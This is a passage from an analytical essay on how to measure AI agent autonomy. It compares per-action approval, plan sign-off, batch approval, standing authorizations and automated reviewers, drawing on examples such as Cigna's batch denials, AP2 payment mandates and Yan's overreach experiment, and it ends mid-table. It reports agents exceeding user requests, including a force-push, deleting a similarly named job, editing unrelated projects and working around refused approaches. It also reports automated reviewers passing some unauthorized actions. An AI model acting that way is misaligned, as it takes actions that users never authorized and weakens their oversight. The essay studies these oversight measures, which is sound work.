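There is some evidence that approvals cluster. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that the autonomy they reported giving agents varied much more between developers than between activities. The survey relied on self-reports, and the researchers didn't intend the sample to be representative. Baumann and colleagues measured the share of finished code that agents wrote. The average was 55.3%, but agents wrote practically all of the code in 41% of sessions and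 none of it in 25%. This share doesn't measure approval, since a programmer can approve every step while the agent writes every line, but it does show that an average may resemble few of the sessions it summarizes.

Permission rules based on the kind of action have the opposite effect. If every agent may edit project files freely but must ask before submitting a computation, approvals spread evenly across tasks, and nearly every task contains both kinds of action. The last row of the table shows this case, where the share is even higher than under independence. Most organizations probably have some users who approve everything, some who approve nothing, and rules that treat all of them alike. Their task figures will usually fall somewhere between 30% and 97%. The action figure alone isn't enough to work out where, so the log also has to record which task each action belonged to.

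The 30% is a minimum only if tasks are equally long. If one autonomous task has 90 actions and nine supervised tasks have ten each, half the actions are autonomous but only a tenth of the tasks are.

### What a sample gives weight to

Long tasks also count for more in a random sample of tool calls, as they did in Anthropic's sample. Suppose an AI company has three customers, and humans approve either all of a customer's actions or none.

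| Customer | Tasks | Actions per task | Total actions | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 100 | 90 | 9,000 | All |
| Lamp shop | 150 | 6 | 900 | None |
| Restaurant booking service | 50 | 2 | 100 | All |

The lamp shop is the only customer whose agent works alone, so the autonomous share is 9% of actions, 50% of tasks or 33% of customers. The share of actions measures how often the AI company's model acts without approval, and the share of tasks measures how much of the work gets done that way. The share of customers measures how common the practice is among them, which is also roughly what a survey of companies measures.

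A measurer who has sampled actions can recover the task figure by weighting each one by one divided by the number of actions in its task. A typical sample of 1,000 actions would contain 900 from the software company, 90 from the lamp shop and ten from the booking service. After weighting, these count as 10, 15 and 5, so the lamp shop's share is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The ten booking actions now carry a sixth of the total weight, so a few unusual ones could shift the result. Anthropic can't make this correction for its API figures, including the 73%, because it can't link the calls into sessions.

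### A precedent from the stock market

Regulators met the same problem when they tried to measure high-frequency trading, in which firms use algorithms to place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), covered 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. Its data included about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, such as new, changed and cancelled orders.

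They identified high-frequency trading in two ways. The first was to flag 20 of the 394 trading groups as high-frequency firms, based on their main business, and count everything those firms did. The second was to count all of a firm's trading in a stock if the fastest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that stock took less than 100 milliseconds.

| Method | Share of value traded | Share of trades | Share of orders |
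|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's main business | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Speed of orders | 43% | 49% | 76% |

The high-frequency share of the same month's trading therefore ranges from 24% to 76%, partly because the estimates use different units. The shares in the first row imply that high-frequency firms sent about three times as many orders per trade as everyone else, and that their average trade was about a quarter smaller. Orders resemble an agent's tool calls in that many produce no result and the busiest participants dominate any count of them.

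Most of the gap between the two rows comes from investment banks, which trade very fast in some stocks although high-frequency trading isn't their main business. On the Spanish exchange, the first method gives a high-frequency share of zero, because none of the flagged firms was a direct member, while the second gives 32% of value traded. Bouveret and colleagues present the two methods as a lower and a probable upper bound, but on the Italian exchange the "lower" figure was 25% of value traded and the "upper" one 20%. The overall share also depends on the cut-off, rising from 37% of value traded with a limit of 50 milliseconds to 60% with a limit of 500.

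ESMA's announcement, carried by Mondo Visione as *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014), led with high-frequency trading's share of value traded, which ranged from 24% to 43%. That is a fair summary for someone interested in the value of trades, but someone worried about overloaded exchange computers would have needed the figures for orders.

These shares don't measure trading without humans, because slower algorithms can also trade alone. But the EU's legal definition of high-frequency trading, which Bouveret and colleagues quote, does require a system that works "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". Under that definition, a trader who sets up an algorithm in the morning hasn't intervened in the individual trades it makes at noon. The lamp shop's managers left open whether the manager's $50 rule made the $40 refund a human decision,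 and by the same reasoning it would not.

### When software filters the cases first

A count can also miss cases that never reach the stage being measured. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines this problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing, but many real decisions have several stages, some manual and some automated, and it is often unclear which stage is "the decision". Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, explains that a process can therefore have human input overall even though some of the people in it have their cases handled without any.

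Suppose the lamp shop now has the agent close any complaint that arrives without a photograph, and a clerk decide whether to refund the rest. Of 400 complaints in a month, the agent closes 100 and the clerk decides the other 300. The shop's autonomous share is zero if it counts only final-stage decisions, but 25% if it counts complaints, because the agent refused 100 customers without a human considering their complaints.

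The unit in such a process should be the case, followed from arrival to outcome, and the count should include every case that ended early. A rejection by a filter then counts as an outcome, so the total does not depend on where the shop's filter sits in the process.

The results should also separate favourable outcomes from unfavourable ones. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization system for visitors who don't need a visa. The system checks each application against databases and risk profiles and issues the authorization automatically if it finds no match. If there is a match, officials in the responsible country decide. If 950 of 1,000 applications produced no match, the autonomous share would be 95%, but a human would have considered every refusal. The lamp shop's autonomous share is much lower, but all 100 of its autonomous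 outcomes were refusals.

Software can influence every case without deciding any. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined applicants more or less closely depending on the level. When campaigners challenged it, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". If so, the share of cases decided autonomously would be zero.

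For a process like this, the measurer also needs a second figure, counted by stage, for the share of cases in which software determined how closely a human looked. That figure would have included every application the visa tool sorted.

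## Approving each action and signing off each task

A customer of the lamp shop wants an $80 refund for a floor lamp that arrived with a torn shade. The refund is over the agent's $50 limit, so a clerk has to take part. The shop could bring the clerk in when the agent is about to pay, before it starts settling the complaint, or once it has prepared everything but sent nothing. The log would show a "yes" in all three cases, although the clerk would be approving something different each time.

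### What the clerk sees and decides

With per-action approval, the clerk first hears of the case when the agent tries to pay. The shop's software holds that one tool call and shows the clerk a line such as "Refund $80 to the card used for order 2093?" If the clerk clicks yes, the payment goes through and the agent continues. This approval covers only that amount to that card. Clicking no stops only the payment. The agent has already decided alone that the damage was genuine and that a refund was better than a new shade, and it will also write the reply alone.

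Sign-off on a plan comes earlier. The agent studies the case and lists what it intends to do: refund $80, let the customer keep the lamp and report the torn shade to the supplier. The clerk can accept the list, change it or send it back. The clerk now considers whether to offer a refund or a new shade, a choice that wasn't in the payment prompt. But the clerk doesn't see how the agent carries out the plan. The agent words the apology and decides what to do if the customer's card has expired.

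An agent may also do a lot before it presents its plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads files and runs shell commands to explore the project while planning. Normally, it needs the user's approval only for edits to the source code.

When signing off on a finished result, the clerk sees the exact amount and wording before releasing them, so this sign-off covers details that a plan leaves open. But it covers only the effects that are held until the clerk approves them. If the agent emailed the supplier while preparing the case, the clerk learns of that email too late to stop it. Programmers sign off this way on a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the shared code.

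### What production systems show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses public documentation to examine 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen offer runtime approval, in which the agent pauses until a human answers. Most of the 15 ask for approval of single commands or calls. For example, Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked about each terminal command. Approval of whole plans is rarer. Devin, a programming agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later the pull request, so one task can receive two sign-offs.

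The human's options vary too. The simplest prompt offers only "allow" and "deny". The most common type can also save the answer, as with an "always allow" button, so that one approval covers later actions as well. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the human edit an action before approving it. A measurer should record such edits separately. If a clerk changes $80 to $60 and then clicks yes, the clerk has controlled the outcome quite closely, but a log that records only "allow" or "deny" shows an ordinary approval.

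Wang and colleagues also compared how much the human can see at the moment of decision.

| What is on the screen | What the human is approving | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | One call | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default |
| The text of the command | One command | Claude Code by default |
| The command and the reason it may be risky | Wider permissions | Gemini CLI |
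| The lines that the agent wants to add and remove | A file edit or pull request | Claude Code, Devin |
| An outline of the steps | A whole task | Devin |

The commonest prompts, those for single commands, show the least, while the fullest displays accompany file edits and plans. (The survey counted systems, not prompts, so it can't say what share of all approvals people give on so little information.)

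A reader can see the full text of a command and still learn very little from it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the automated reviewer in the code editor Cursor and gives the example of a command that runs a script, where safety depends on what the script contains. Cursor's reviewer can open the file before it decides, but a person with a one-line prompt would have to find it. A log should therefore include what the prompt displayed, since that limits what the person could have judged.

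Most actions never trigger an approval request. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can act freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists what triggers a request, including network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits to files outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website. It illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Even if a person had approved all 720, 92.8% of the actions would count as autonomous under a rule that exempts only individually approved actions. The proportions depend on the settings and the work, but a company can truthfully say that it uses per-action approval while its agents take nine-tenths of their actions without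 it.

### Why users approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. It published the newer figures in August as part of its case for starting most new Claude Code sessions with automated review instead of human approval.

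Anthropic suggests that many users approve the prompts by reflex and review plans more carefully. Practitioners' own accounts give this some support. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate such habits. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, most of which the testers approved, also suggests that users approve by reflex.

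The other explanation is that the prompts mostly concern safe commands, which Anthropic thinks likely, while plans invite revision. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and useful, a user who studies each one will approve 97%. A high approval rate doesn't require fatigue. OpenAI's automated reviewer doesn't get tired or bored, and it approved 713 of the 720 requests (99%) in the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, though it may have been too lenient.

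Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing a command. The menu that Anthropic documents for Claude Code has two options for approving a plan, which differ in how Claude will get approval for its later edits, and one for rejecting it, "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Users can edit the plan themselves, but someone who likes nearly all of it and wants a different file name may well reject it, because they only have to write a sentence and Claude hasn't built anything yet that they would have to throw away.

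One task can also produce several rejections. Suppose 100 tasks each end with an approved plan, and users reject 39% of all the plans presented. The roughly 64 rejections could be one in each of 64 tasks or four in each of 16 tasks. In the second case, users accepted the first plan in 84 of the 100 tasks.

Part of the gap may come from the unit being counted. A plan contains many steps, and a user who dislikes one of them can reject the whole plan. If users objected to 3% of steps, whether they saw them in separate prompts or in a plan, and each objection were independent of the others, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans without being any more attentive to plans than to prompts.

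The users may also differ, since many people who see a plan have asked for one, while permission prompts appear whether or not the user wants them.

Anthropic could learn more by grouping the approval prompts by what each command does. Users who read the prompts should refuse much more often when a command deletes files or has nothing to do with the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. If users approve without reading, they will refuse dangerous commands about as rarely as harmless ones. For plans, the useful evidence is what people type after choosing "keep planning". "Don't touch the customer database" shows that someone looked for harm, while "use a different chart library" shows a preference.

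An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly. Researchers could randomly show users the same questionable step either in a permission prompt or as a line in a plan, then count only the refusals that mention that step. If users caught it more often in the plan, the format must have made the difference. The two percentages alone don't justify giving plan sign-offs more weight than per-action approvals.

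### When a sign-off covers a later step

A programmer tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent tidies the code, combines a dozen small saved changes into one, and then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared copy of that work and can erase a colleague's changes. It is unclear whether the programmer approved the force-push.

The request to "clean up" arguably authorized the force-push, because an experienced programmer knows that once the agent has combined changes that were already in the shared copy, it can't normally update that copy without one. But the programmer may have meant only the formatting, and may not have known that a colleague had added anything. Anthropic uses this example and concludes that the request doesn't authorize force-pushing because it doesn't name it. Anthropic also doesn't treat one earlier approval of a similar action as a pattern.

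The companies that build automated reviewers have had to write rules for such cases. Anthropic's Claude Code lifts a block only if the user names the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Telling Claude "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user hasn't said which branch (a separate line of work in the code). The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. In OpenAI's Codex, a user who overrides the automated reviewer's refusal gets one retry of that exact action. Gomes and McPeak ask whether the user's request justifies the action, and want a clearer signal from the user when the consequences are greater.

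The strictest rule, under which a sign-off covers only the actions it names, would not work for counting. A plan to "correct the returns page" would not cover opening or saving the page, so signing off a task would amount to approving each action. But if a sign-off covered everything an agent did in pursuit of the goal, "clean up the PR" would cover almost anything.

A measurer can instead ask for more detail when more is at stake. Under this rule, a sign-off covers a later action if it meets all of these conditions:

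- The text that the human approved names the action, or names a step that the action is an ordinary way of carrying out.
- If the action is hard to undo, spends money or affects other people, the text names the action itself and its specifics, such as the branch, the recipient or the amount.
- The human has not ruled the action out, either before the sign-off or since.
- The agent has not changed the relevant part of the plan after the human approved it.

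| What the human signed off | What the agent did next | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the PR" | Corrected the indentation | Yes, as an ordinary part of cleaning up |
| "Clean up the PR" | Force-pushed | No, because the text names neither the action nor the branch |
| "Combine the changes and force-push the lamp-photos branch" | Force-pushed that branch | Yes |
| The same plan | Force-pushed the branch again the next day, after new work | No, because the plan included one force-push |
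| "Cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | No, because the agent chose the target |
| "Refund $80 for order 2093" | Refunded $95, to include the postage | No, because the amount is different |

The job with the similar name comes from Anthropic's log of incidents. It might have belonged to someone else.

An action outside the sign-off counts as autonomous unless a human approved it separately. Suppose people signed off the plans for 100 tasks, in which agents made 1,000 changes, and approved no changes separately. Two coders applying this rule agree that the plans covered 850 changes and left out 100, but disagree about the other 50. The autonomous share is therefore between 10% and 15%, whereas it would be zero if each sign-off covered its whole task. The measurer should publish the range and the plans that caused the disagreement.

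Using a model as the coder would be cheaper, but it would probably overcount approvals. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. A model coding old logs could easily make the same mistake.

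A person who gives an agent access to a resource has not signed off on everything the agent could do with it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another interviewee found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and rewrote the project's introductory page. The agents may not have exceeded their permissions, but the extra changes went beyond the request, so a sign-off on the request would not have covered them.

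Refusals also vary in scope. A third interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people reject either one action or a whole approach. Few logs will record that distinction, which is one more reason to count whatever follows a refusal as a new action.

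### Reviews, questions and interruptions

In the same survey, 52% said they check the result once the agent has finished. That check counts as sign-off if it happens before the work takes effect. If an agent changes code on a programmer's own computer, the changes don't normally reach customers until someone merges and releases them, so a check before the merge is sign-off on a result. If a clerk reviews yesterday's refunds, the agent has already paid them, so the refunds were still autonomous. The clerk may recover some of the money or ask the manager to lower the limit, which is a reason to report the review as part of effective control.

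A person can sign off a task without approving each action in it. For example, Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Code edits files in the project folder without asking and the user looks through the changes afterwards. Those edits are autonomous in a count of actions, but in a count of tasks the work has a human sign-off if the user reads the changes before merging them.

Agents also stop to ask questions, and most of these are not requests for approval. In its February study, Anthropic found that 11% of the stops Claude Code made on its own were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Claude Code stopped more often to clarify a vague request (13%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Counting every stop as a request for approval would give about nine times the true number.

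The answer to a question can still contain an approval. If the lamp shop's agent asks "Shall I refund $80 for order 2093 or send a new shade?" and the clerk replies "refund", the clerk has approved that payment. If the agent only asks for the order number, the clerk's answer approves nothing. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a programming agent that can switch to planning without a human decision when a task looks ambiguous, and notes that this "is not a permission prompt". The user signs off only by accepting the plan.

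Of the practitioners surveyed, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. In the Anthropic study, the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but not that they approved what the agent had already done. A lack of interruptions doesn't show approval either, because the log can look the same whether a programmer watched closely for an hour and had no reason to step in or nobody was there. Interruptions should therefore be reported separately and should not lower the autonomous share.

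## Batch approval and standing authorization

The lamp shop's clerk releases the day's 60 refunds with one click. A measurer could record that click as 60 human approvals, one, or none, depending mainly on what the clerk could see.

If the screen shows each refund with the customer's photograph of the damage and the agent's reason for paying, and the clerk can untick any of them, then the click covers 60 cases that the clerk was able to judge. If the screen lists only names and amounts, the clerk could notice that one customer appears twice, but not that the damage in a photograph looks as if it was done with a hammer. If the screen shows only "60 refunds, $2,310", the clerk has approved a total without being able to judge any individual refund.

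A batch approval should count as human approval of a particular case only if the person could see the facts that mattered in that case and could remove it from the batch without rejecting the rest. A measurer can check both conditions by looking at the software. Showing that the person read the list requires a separate test.

### Cigna's 300,000 denials

The best-documented example of batch approval comes from health insurance and involves no AI agent. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum on a system that the US insurer Cigna called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software checked claims against Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness and flagged the mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. One of the doctors said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", and former employees said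 that the doctors saw no patient records.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna later described the report as "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's Payer Issues.

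The numbers come from Cigna's spreadsheets, while the account of what the doctors saw comes from former employees, most of them anonymous. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the lawyers suing Cigna inferred the bulk confirmation from the speed. But ProPublica also had an on-the-record statement from Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the work on the list, that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

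If any signature counts as approval, humans made all 300,000 denials and the autonomous share is zero. If a signature counts only when the human could see the facts of the case, the share is 100%, assuming the former employees are right. Counting each click as one decision gives about 6,000 human decisions, at 50 claims per click. None of these methods gives the autonomous share of all the claims that went through PXDX, because ProPublica couldn't establish how many the software approved.

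Some patients later got an individual decision. Nick van Terheyden appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside doctor overturned it seven months after the test. These reviews came too late to change the count, as a clerk's check of yesterday's refunds would. They were probably rare, since Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal.

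PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a purchase through a shopping agent in which the user approves the final basket. This resembles batch approval but is closer to per-task sign-off, because the user can see each item and the items usually belong to one errand. The experimental agent that asked its user to vouch once for an email containing ten to-do items is a better example of batch approval, because one approval covered ten separate tasks that the user might not have read.

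### What a standing authorization has to specify

Unlike batch approval, a standing authorization covers cases that don't yet exist when the human decides, so the human can judge only its terms. A measurer should record five of these terms.

| Term | The lamp shop's refund rule | What can go wrong in a count |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The manager | The "rule" may be a default that the software company chose and nobody at the shop has seen |
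| Scope | Refunds | The manager was thinking of broken lamps, but the rule also covers late deliveries |
| Limits | $50 per refund | There is no daily limit, so 380 refunds could cost up to $19,000 in a month |
| Expiry | None | The rule still applies after the manager who wrote it has left |
| Revocability | The manager can change it at any time | Changing it doesn't recover money that the agent has already paid out |

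People can easily overlook who wrote a standing authorization. Anthropic, for example, wrote the list of read-only tools that Claude Code runs without asking, so users haven't authorized those actions in the way the manager authorized refunds.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give standing authorization a formal definition. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking:

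*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

*A* is the set of all actions available to the agent. An action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if it fits the task as the person meant it (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the authority the institution has given the agent (ι). The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks at its boundary. If an action falls outside the envelope, the agent must pass the matter to a human or do nothing.

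In their example, a company's agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the fare rises by no more than $200, and the airline data it uses is less than 15 minutes old. A rebooking that costs $150 more but relies on yesterday's prices is therefore outside the envelope, although it is below the spending limit. The lamp shop's $50 limit likewise expresses only part of ι. A log of 380 refunds below $50 doesn't show whether the agent had a photograph of the right lamp each time.

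Armesto and Kolb also define a version for cases where nobody can be sure that an action passes the tests. The agent may act if the probability that the action passes all four is above a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. Suppose the lamp shop requires 80% confidence for a $10 refund and 95% for a $50 one. If the agent is 90% sure that the carrier broke the lamp, it pays a $10 refund but asks a human about a $50 one. This is sensible, but the agent's own confidence then determines which cases a human sees. If a software update made the agent more confident, the autonomous share could rise even though nobody had changed a rule.

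Actions that are permitted separately may also be forbidden together. Armesto and Kolb's example is a company that lets a person draft a payment or approve one, but not do both in the same workflow. A measurer who checks each action against the rules separately would miss this. (The framework is conceptual, and its authors haven't tested it on a deployed system.)

### Payment mandates as a worked case

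Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, puts standing authorization into a form that a measurer can read. Google released version 0.2 on April 28, 2026, as PPC Land reported, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what someone has authorized. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. The protocol has two modes. In the "human present" mode, the user sees the finished purchase and signs *closed* mandates for exactly that purchase. In the "human not present" mode, the user signs *open* mandates that contain conditions, such as a budget or a list of permitted shops. The agent later finds a purchase that meets the conditions and signs the closed mandates itself.

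AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample open mandate for one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, in women's size 9, from one named shop. The mandate expires an hour after it is signed. The agent signs the closed mandate for the $199 purchase 19 seconds after the open one is signed, with almost nothing left to decide. The same documentation suggests that a user could ask for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000, which leaves the agent to choose the seats and decide what counts as near.

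A purchase had per-action approval if the user signed the closed mandate, and ran under a standing authorization if the agent signed it. But the protocol also allows a trusted agent company to sign with its own key in place of the user's, in which case the measurer has to check that the company obtained the user's consent.

A purchase that starts under a standing authorization can also end up needing per-action approval, because a shop that isn't sure it can meet the user's conditions may require the user to come back and confirm. Unlike the lamp shop's $50 limit on orders, AP2 also guards against an agent using one authorization for several purchases. It forbids the agent to present another open mandate until the other side has rejected the previous one.

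### Whose decision is it?

The way ordinary organizations operate supports the finance director's view of the $40 refund. Armesto and Kolb write that institutions delegate by approving rules rather than individual actions, and no company could operate if its managers had to approve each use of their own policies.

People who write about agent payments tend to agree with the head of customer service. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that agents "can decide if, when, and how to transact" within their instructions. AP2 calls its "human not present" mode "autonomous".

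The finance director's comparison with a cashier supports both of them. Most people would say the manager made the policy and the cashier gave the refund. The shop is responsible for all its refunds, whoever pays them, so nobody needs a count to establish responsibility. A count is useful for showing how often anyone considered the individual case.

They disagree most about rules that leave some judgment to the agent. Suppose 100 of March's 380 small refunds were for parcels the carrier had reported lost, and a separate rule told the agent to refund all of those. The other 280 small refunds required the agent to judge the damage. A clerk individually approved March's other 20 refunds.

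| What counts as human approval | Autonomous refunds | Autonomous share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that a human set (finance director) | 0 | 0% |
| A rule, but only if it settles the outcome | 280 | 70% |
| Only a human's look at the case (head of customer service) | 380 | 95% |

The finance director's count really measures disobedience, since only actions that break the rules can raise it above zero.

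The main figure should be the 95%. The 70% separates judgment from routine, but coders would often disagree about how much a rule leaves open. The 100 refunds that a rule settled completely should have a separate line, because without it a reader can't distinguish an agent that judges photographs from one that repeats what the carrier reported.

### "Don't ask again"

Users grant many standing authorizations with a click in the middle of other work. Suppose a programmer's agent asks to run a set of tests, and the programmer chooses "don't ask again". The agent runs the tests 199 more times that month. The first run had per-action approval, and the others ran under a standing authorization. If the log marks all 200 runs as "allowed by user", a careless analyst would report a per-action approval rate of 100% instead of the correct 0.5%.

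The programmer made that rule in response to one case and may not have thought about the others. A log should record which rule allowed each action, and when and how the user created it.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly the same things. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If they are shares of the rule writers, about a quarter of all users did.

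Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. Because the second figure counts sessions rather than users, a small group of heavy users could account for most of it. The 62% includes users who clicked "don't ask again" only once.

All these figures describe the authority users have given agents. A rule may match one command a week for one user and thousands for another, so none of the percentages gives a share of actions. When programmers bypass every prompt, they give the agent a standing authorization with no limits. Under the finance director's position, everything the agent did in those sessions would count as approved by a human.

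Rules can also stop applying when the user changes modes. In auto mode, Claude Code still follows narrow rules, such as one that allows a program for tidying code. It suspends broad rules, because they would let commands skip the automated reviewer, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. The same user's command can therefore run under a standing authorization in one mode and after automated review in another. The June data predate Anthropic's decision in August to make auto mode the default for many users.

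### An experiment with 113 people

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people who write their own rules control an agent better than people who answer a stream of prompts. The participants were 113 US adults from outside the software industry.

The participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day, in which it sorted email, organized a trip to the airport and dealt with the aftermath. It proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and Yan calls these "overreach". They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages.

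One group of participants approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

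| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Proposed actions that ran without a human yes | 0% | 44% | 33% |

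The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from those who approved every action remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but total time didn't fall reliably once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

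Most of the overreach went ahead because participants chose to be asked about actions and then approved them. The 35 participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". They faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

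An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so it doesn't count as standing authorization. The 133 actions had per-action approval and the 15 had standing authorization. A company that reported how many of its users wrote rules would greatly overstate how much those rules decided.

Both actions in the private information category were overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and two chose "allow". If everyone had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any required action. But the participants didn't know which requests would come, so choosing "ask" wasn't foolish.

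The reason people in this group said yes so often is less clear. They saw only the cases they had chosen to be asked about, so the 66.8% comes from a selected set of actions. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all 245 overreach actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. People who have just set rules may assume that whatever still reaches them is probably fine, but Yan's data can't show whether they do.

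The comparison with automated review also needs care, because the reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants for a final decision. The 53.9% therefore measures people's answers after a model had filtered out some routine prompts, and it is weak evidence of how well a model would decide alone.

Yan initially assigned participants at random but later added some only to the group with rules. The gap between that group and the one that approved everything was slightly larger among the first 94 participants, at 25.0 points. The day was simulated and nobody could lose real money or messages, so people may have been more permissive than with their own accounts.

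The last row of the table, calculated from Yan's counts, gives a reason not to treat the autonomous share as a measure of safety. More actions ran without human approval under automated review (44%) than under user-written rules (33%), yet participants blocked more overreach under automated review. They also reported similarly high levels of control in all three groups.

### How to code automated review

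An action that only a model has approved should count as autonomous. Anthropic describes its reviewer as "a substitute for a human approver", so the reviewer's approval should not count as a human's. If a second model's approval did count as human approval, a company could reduce its share of autonomous actions to zero by adding a model that approved everything.

The reviewer's instructions are another standing authorization. People wrote them, and Anthropic's customers can list the systems they trust and the kinds of action to block, but the model still has to determine whether the instructions fit the case.

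Counting actions approved by an automated reviewer as autonomous can make a company's figure look worse after a sensible change. In OpenAI's illustration, if a person approved all 720 requests, the autonomous share would be 92.8%. If an automated reviewer handled them instead, 100% of the actions that ran would be autonomous, although the agent would be doing almost the same work. A company with no review would also score 100%. A report should therefore list actions that passed automated review separately within the autonomous total, ideally with the reviewer's catch rate.

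Several controls often act on one request, and the measurer should code the action by whatever finally let it run.

| What happened | How to code the action |
|---|---|
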